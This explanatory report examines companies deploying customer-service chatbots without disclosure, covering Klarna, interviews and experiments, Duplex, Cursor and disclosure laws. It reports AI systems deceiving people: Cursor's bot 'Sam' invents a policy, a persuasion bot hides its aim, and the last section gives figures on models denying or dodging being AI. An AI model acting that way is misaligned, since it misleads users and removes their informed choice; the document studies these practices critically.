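Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, shows how favourable early figures can be followed by doubts. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It gave these results:

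| Measure | Klarna's figure for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to resolve a request | Under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% |
| Customer satisfaction | On a par with employees |
| Workload | Equal to 700 full-time employees |
| Expected effect on profit in 2024 | $40 million |

On these figures, Klarna's assistant did better than Taobao's agent on every measure, since it reduced repeat contacts without lowering satisfaction. In May 2025, however, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that this had led to "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reports that he now saw investing in human support as the way forward. Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI.

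The two accounts could both be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady while a minority with difficult problems gets much worse service. At Taobao, fewer than one in ten of the agent's chats ended in an emotional escalation, but those customers waited longer, came back more often and gave far lower ratings. A company that judges its bot by averages could easily miss them. Klarna's early figures also covered only one month, when customers with simple questions may have been the most likely to finish with the assistant.

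Klarna only partly changed course. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would continue not to replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test in which these agents log in and work remotely, in what Siemiatkowski called an Uber-type arrangement. He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna was outsourcing, so at least part of the plan was to replace some human agents with others, rather than to replace AI with people.

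CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* also disputes that Klarna had turned away from AI. Later events support this view. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that in November 2026 the company began testing an assistant that helps customers shop, make bookings and return goods.

Siemiatkowski brought people back so that customers would know "there will be always a human if you want". He was promising access to a person, which 87% of Gartner's respondents called essential, and a company can keep that promise while AI answers most chats. But the promise is useful only to customers who can tell when they haven't yet reached a person.

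## When customers object to having been deceived

Company records usually end before a customer could find out that an apparent employee was software. Ruth changed her mind about Emma a week after the refund, when the phone company had stopped asking her about it. The little evidence about people who do find out comes from some interviews, a few experiments that tell participants at the end that they dealt with a machine, and public cases in which a company's undisclosed use of one became news. Much of this evidence doesn't separate anger at being misled from anger at bad service.

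### Interviews about hidden bots

Castillo, Canhoto and Said, in *The Dark Side of AI-powered Service Interactions*, interviewed 27 people in Malta in the summer of 2019 about customer service chatbots they had used in the past year. They report that customers felt deceived when a company had led them to believe they were dealing with an employee and they then found out it was a chatbot. Interviewees called companies "unfair" and "dishonest" if they chose not to identify a bot, or made it write imperfect text to pass for a person. The researchers use an existing term, "counterfeit service encounters", for these cases and compare the experience to finding out that one has bought counterfeit goods.

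Castillo and colleagues give no count of the people who felt this way. Gnewuch and colleagues later cited the study as finding that customers "feel fooled", which sounds more general than 27 conversations can support. The sample also limits what the study can show about how common the feeling is. The researchers accepted only people who could describe a conversation with a chatbot, which left out anyone who still believed the bot was an employee. They asked about frustration and loss because they were studying how service goes wrong.

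The interviews are more useful for showing what customers object to, and part of the objection is practical. One manager expected companies to identify a chatbot because she "would have to change the way I pose the question". Others did not know whether to write in keywords, whether to be friendly or curt, or how to convey that their problem was important. Ruth wanted to know for this reason, even when she was content with a bot. Customers held themselves as responsible as the company for this confusion, since they thought they might lack the skill to spot a bot. Blaming themselves makes sense if they only wanted to know how to write their messages, but it would be odd if they were objecting to the company's dishonesty.

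Concealment also affected later conversations. A 46-year-old head of advisory services said that chatbots "are hidden much better than before" and that he was now on the lookout for them. Castillo and colleagues warn that such customers may mistake a real employee for a bot. A company that hides its bots can therefore make customers suspicious of its own employees and those of other companies.

The angriest customers in the study left the company or complained on social media, but the researchers' examples involve bad service. One woman got her problem resolved only after about three months and a public complaint on Twitter. Another customer cancelled because he was "fed up". In the researchers' model, deception can lead to the same reactions, but none of the customers they quote left because a company had hidden a bot.

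The eight interviews that van der Goot and colleagues held before their pizza experiment seem to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers sum them up with one participant's remark, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine." All eight appreciated the immediate full refund, which some brought up repeatedly. They also liked Sara's friendly tone. Their overall opinion stayed the same when they chatted with the version that introduced itself as a chatbot, although some found its apologies less sincere once they knew the conversation was scripted.

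Seven of the eight interviewees had already concluded that the unlabelled Sara was not human, and the eighth suspected a robot with a human supervisor. None had been fooled, so they had no deception to object to. Their interviews show that people can be happy with a bot they recognise as one, as long as it gives them what they came for.

The two studies therefore differ in two ways. In Malta, some customers had discovered a hidden bot, and the interviews concentrated on conversations that had failed. In the pizza interviews, nearly everyone had recognised the bot, and it had solved the problem. Neither study covers a customer like Ruth, who got her refund from a convincing "Emma" and learned afterwards that Emma was a bot.

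### Experiments that reveal something at the end

A researcher could create Ruth's situation by letting a bot pass for an employee, telling some people the truth after the conversation, and comparing their reactions with those of people who weren't told. Mozafari and colleagues came close by disclosing only at the end that Leon was a chatbot. But participants who saw no label already leaned towards thinking Leon was one, so the news probably surprised few of them.

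Düppre and Roth (2023), in *The influence of chatbot disclosure on customer reuse intention*, report an online experiment with a human-like chatbot. Disclosure after the conversation led people to see the chatbot more as a social actor, which made them more willing to use it again, but it also directly lowered that willingness. The direct effect is what one would expect if people disliked learning the truth late. It does not show that they were less willing to use the chatbot again overall, because the other effect works in the opposite direction.

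People react more clearly when they learn that a chatbot has manipulated them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's advice before and after a debriefing that revealed the manipulation. Some of them had used an interface designed to expose the chatbot's tactics, and others had not. The table gives their average ratings:

| Rating of the advice | Without the interface: before | After | With the interface: before | After |
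|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Helpful | 4.75 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would rely on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The advice had not changed between the two ratings, so the drop reflects what people had learned about it. Rating the same thing twice might also have lowered the scores a little, and the ratings alone cannot rule this out because everyone received the debriefing. Participants who had used the interface already had a low opinion of the advice before the debriefing. They rated it even lower afterwards, although their accuracy ratings fell less than the other group's.

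These participants had a good reason to change their minds, because manipulative advice is less likely to be right. Ruth has no such reason to revise her opinion of the refund, since the money is in her account whoever sent it. But she can revise her opinion of the company's honesty, and of anything else that Emma told her. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that people may lose a good impression when they learn they were tricked, but it doesn't show how much learning that they had dealt with a machine would damage customers' good impression of a service that solved their problem.

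An experiment could test whether customers object to having been deceived even when their problem was solved. A convincing bot with a human name would solve every customer's problem. A few days later, the researchers would tell a random half of the customers that it had been a bot, and ask all of them whether they would use the company again. The researchers could also vary whether the bot told a personal story or denied being a machine, to learn which kinds of concealment people mind. Such trials may be rare because a company would have to agree to deceive its customers and then admit it.

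### Google Duplex and Cursor

Two public cases help separate objections to concealment from objections to errors, because one involved no error. In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a feature that made telephone calls on a user's behalf. In one recording, Duplex booked an appointment at a hair salon in a voice that said "um" and "mm-hmm", and nobody told the employee that the caller was software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google said it would build disclosure into the feature.

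Critics of Duplex objected to the concealment, particularly to hesitations that seemed designed to make the voice pass for a person's, although the salon got a booking and the user got a haircut. This is good evidence that some people object to such deception even when it causes no practical harm, but it is weak evidence about customers. Duplex deceived an employee answering a business's phone, and most of the people who complained had heard a recording rather than taken the call. An onlooker can condemn a practice in principle without knowing how it would feel to get a quick booking from it.

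In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company and got a reply from "Sam" saying that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI support bot that had made it up. Users spread the news online, and several said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then apologised and explained that a bot had written the reply. The company said it would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

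The users who cancelled after reading about the one-device rule did not yet know that Sam was a bot, so they were angry about the rule and would have been just as angry if an employee had invented it. Criticism of the human name and the missing label came after the company revealed that Sam was a bot.

Concealment still contributed to the harm. A programmer who knew that a bot had written the email might have suspected that it had made up the policy and asked for confirmation, but an explanation from "Sam" sounded official. Cursor's promised label would help users decide how much to trust a reply, though it would not stop the bot from making up another policy. A label would help Ruth in the same way if a bot told her that the phone company never refunds a charge after 30 days.

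The two cases are a poor guide to how often customers object. They became known because people were angry, while cases in which customers discovered a hidden bot and didn't mind go unreported.

### Hiding what the bot is for

A company can tell customers they are talking to a bot and still hide what the bot is trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure in an experiment on political persuasion rather than customer service. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal this goal.

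A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, which they had to leave on the screen for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the conversation. For the last third, the card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The bot behaved the same way for everyone.

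| What participants saw | Rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) | "I feel deceived" (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 1.78 |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 1.74 |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points | 2.02 |

The AI label had no measurable effect on how far people changed their minds, how warmly they felt towards the bot, or how manipulative they found it. The study ruled out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The bot persuaded people about half as much when they also learned what it was trying to do. This group found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the label did (by 0.34 points out of seven) and was more in favour of penalising the campaign (by 0.35). The two groups also differed only slightly in how deceived they felt, and both mostly disagreed that they had been deceived.

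The result for the label does not show that people don't care whether they are talking to a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards, 98% of those who had seen no label said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so at most 2% could have learned this from a label. Even if the label had stopped the bot from persuading those people at all, the average rise in support would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point (0.02 × 12.6), which is too small a change for the experiment to detect.

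The result does show that a prominent label adds little when people already recognise a bot. Nearly 98% of those shown the label remembered it, so few had overlooked it. A phone company whose chat window is obviously automated can probably say so without losing anything. The experiment can't show what happens when a label corrects a false belief, as it would for a borrower on a convincing sales call or for Ruth with Emma. It also can't show whether a label would make people avoid the conversation, since participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the bot.

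Scores for felt deception were low even though the bot had orders to hide its aim. Some participants had read those orders before the conversation began, so the bot could hardly deceive them about its purpose, and the others never found out. Nobody in this experiment discovered a hidden aim afterwards and then rated the conversation, as participants did in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

Service bots can have hidden aims too. If Ruth asks to cancel her contract, the bot may have instructions to offer her three discounts before it processes the request. She may care more about those instructions than about whether a program or an employee is following them. The experiment suggests that knowing about them could change her behaviour more than the word "AI" would, but political campaigns differ enough from phone contracts that this would need testing.

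### What might make the objection stronger

One would expect customers to object most when a bot denies being a machine, because the company cannot then argue that they drew the wrong conclusion on their own. None of the experiments described so far tested this by randomising whether a bot made such a denial and then revealing the truth. AnswerConnect's question about AI that pretends to be a person is too vague to show how customers react to a false denial. The closest direct evidence concerns another active attempt to mislead. The Maltese customers described adding deliberate mistakes to a bot's text to make it seem human as dishonest.

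**A human persona.** The evidence on names is divided. In earlier interviews that van der Goot and colleagues cite, some people considered a chatbot's human name and picture deceptive. Castillo and colleagues add that customers can easily mistake a bot with a human name for an employee unless the chat says otherwise. But in the pooled comparisons by Gelbrich and colleagues, customers' opinions of bots were closer to their opinions of people when the bots had names. These findings are compatible, because a name may make a conversation more pleasant but also make it more unpleasant to discover that the other party is a bot. Putting the word "AI" beside the name would avoid most of this problem. Emma's story about her own phone bill would still be unacceptable, because it would be false even with the label.

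Failure makes customers angry, as many of the Maltese interviews show, but learning that a bot was responsible can make them less so. Texas A&M (2026) describes a study of hotel chatbots in which telling people at the start that they were talking to a bot reduced their discomfort with inaccurate answers, because they attributed mistakes to the limits of AI and were less likely to suspect deliberate deception. This agrees with the rise in trust that Mozafari and colleagues found after Leon failed. But disclosure in the hotel study also made people more sensitive to deception, which increased the unease they felt from not believing the chatbot.

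In both of these studies, the company told people that they had dealt with a bot. A customer who works it out alone, after an hour of useless replies from a bot with a human name, learns of the failure and the concealment together. She may still excuse the bot's mistake, but she has less reason to excuse the company. How customers find out could therefore matter as much as whether the bot failed, though no experiment described here compares customers who were told with customers who found out on their own.

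The evidence on customers' behaviour is clearest for sales calls, where purchases fell steeply when borrowers learned early in the call that the caller was a bot. It doesn't show how buyers feel when they find out only after buying. The persuasion experiment gives some reason to expect resentment, because people judged a campaign more harshly when they knew that its bot was hiding an attempt to influence them. But buyers usually know that a seller wants to sell, so the fact hidden from them is more often that the caller is a bot than that it is trying to influence them.

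Customers in Malta felt let down when a company left them to a chatbot in an urgent situation. The researchers' example is a payment that fails at a hotel checkout while the guest has a flight to catch. Customers wanted reassurance and blamed the company for withholding its staff. Most of this anger is about the absence of a person, and labelling the bot would not have removed it. But concealment can add to it, since an apology or expression of sympathy loses some of its value when the customer learns it came from a machine. This happened mildly in the pizza interviews, where the complaint was a late delivery of the wrong pizza and the customer got a full refund. A bereaved customer closing a parent's account would have more reason to feel foolish.

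**No route to a person.** Castillo and colleagues found that customers blamed companies for not providing a clear way out of the chatbot. One interviewee asked for at least an hour before an employee helped. This objection is also mainly about access, but here concealment directly affects the outcome, because people who don't know they are dealing with a bot don't know there is anyone to escalate to. Some who did know still didn't ask. One of them, a digital marketing specialist, had to contact a company again after the chat closed without an answer, and realised only in the interview that she had never tried to reach a person.

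On this evidence, concealment bothers customers most when it also puts them at a disadvantage, such as by denying them the chance to phrase a question properly, doubt an invented policy, refuse a loan or ask for an employee. The reaction to Duplex shows that some people object even without such a disadvantage. *Chatbots in Disguise* suggests that merely wondering who is answering may be another disadvantage.

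### Whether satisfaction shows consent

High ratings don't show that customers accept being served by an undisclosed bot, because people can agree only to what they know about. A company could cite such ratings in its defense, but Ruth gave Emma five stars for the refund, the speed and the friendly manner. She didn't know that Emma was software, so her rating can't show that she approved of being served by it. This is true however high the ratings are and whether or not anyone is harmed.

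Such ratings are still evidence that customers got good service, and a company may reasonably use them to decide whether its bot works. Ruth might have been willing to talk to a bot if she had known, but her satisfaction doesn't show that she would have been.

One reply is that customers seldom ask whether they are dealing with a machine. They could find out with a single question if it mattered to them, and by not asking they accept the company's arrangement. Customers also rarely ask whether an employee works for a contractor or reads from a script, and few people think a company needs their consent for either. A call centre could not operate if it had to announce every such fact.

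The reply works for customers who suspect a bot and carry on regardless. It fails for those who suspect nothing, because they won't think to ask, and the more convincing the bot, the more customers will suspect nothing. *RealityTest* adds that people who do wonder often avoid asking directly. In its scenarios, 18% of replies asked about the agent's personal life or background instead, and 11% set it a task that a machine might fail. Participants asked directly most often in commercial settings and less often on dating sites, probably because the question could offend a real person there. Customers who think they may be talking to a tired employee also worry about giving offense, but less so.

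A stronger defence is that most customers would have agreed to deal with a bot if the company had told them. This is plausible for a routine refund, since participants in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues chose a bot as often as a person when both performed equally well, and van der Goot and colleagues' interviewees didn't mind that Sara was a bot. The defence weakens as a company gains more from not telling customers, and it is implausible for the loan calls, because most of the borrowers who bought from the undisclosed bot would apparently not have bought if they had been told early.

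A company can also use a simpler test of what customers would agree to: tell them at the start that they are dealing with a bot and see whether they stay. The company loses little if hardly anyone leaves, but if many do, it can no longer claim that they would have agreed. Some of those who leave may misjudge what the bot can do, but the company can address that by telling customers how often the bot solves their kind of problem.

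Telling customers afterwards is a poor substitute for telling them beforehand. Once Ruth has her refund, she might say that she doesn't mind about Emma, and the company would learn something useful. But she would be judging a conversation that had turned out well, and it would be too late for her to choose a different one.

### What laws and developers require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* explains that it obliges providers of systems such as chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with AI. Users must be told by the first interaction at the latest, but no notice is required where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. In the original proposal, which van der Goot and colleagues quote, the European Commission gave a reason close to the argument about consent, namely that people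 should be able to make an informed decision to continue or step back.

The article does not prescribe a particular design, and this leaves companies a great deal of room. Nearly everyone remembered the card and banners in the persuasion experiment, whereas most people shown the word "chatbot" in Sara's introduction could not pick it out afterwards. Both notices put the fact on the screen, but only the more prominent one reliably reached people. (Memory is an imperfect test, since 29.5% of those who saw no label in the persuasion experiment thought they had seen one.)

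American rules vary by state:

- **California** has had a "bot law" since July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that only handles refunds may fall outside it, and so may one that answers the telephone.
- **Utah** passed a law in 2024, and narrowed it in 2025, that generally requires a business using generative AI to disclose it when a customer clearly asks. Some licensed professions have to volunteer the information in high-risk dealings.
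- **Maine** passed a law in 2025 that requires a clear notice whenever a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

Utah's approach relies on customers to ask, so it does least for people who suspect nothing. Maine's is based on what a customer would probably believe, which fits the evidence better. Van der Goot and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission warned companies in 2020 that undisclosed chatbots mislead consumers and could lead to enforcement action.

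These rules mostly concern what the system is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that for persuasive bots the law should also cover what the system is meant to do. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but do not apply to chatbots. They acknowledge that a company could misdescribe its purpose, so statements of purpose would have to be binding and open to audit.

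AI developers add rules of their own. Anthropic lets a company give Claude a human name, but not have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. The tests in *RealityTest* suggest that such rules do not guarantee that users who ask will be told they are talking to an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in almost 90% of replies to direct questions when it had no role to play, but in fewer than 5% after a one-sentence instruction never to say so. Many of the other replies may have evaded the question, which Anthropic's rule does not clearly forbid.

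Without such an instruction, models given a role such as customer service agent differed widely in how often they disclosed that they were AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 92% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 86%, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so in only 13%, and Google's models were among the least likely to do so. Voice models ranged from 10% to 57%, which is a particular problem on the telephone, where callers can't see a label. Newer models may do better. The wording of the question affected the answer even more than the choice of model, so two customers who asked the same bot the same direct question in different words could get different answers.
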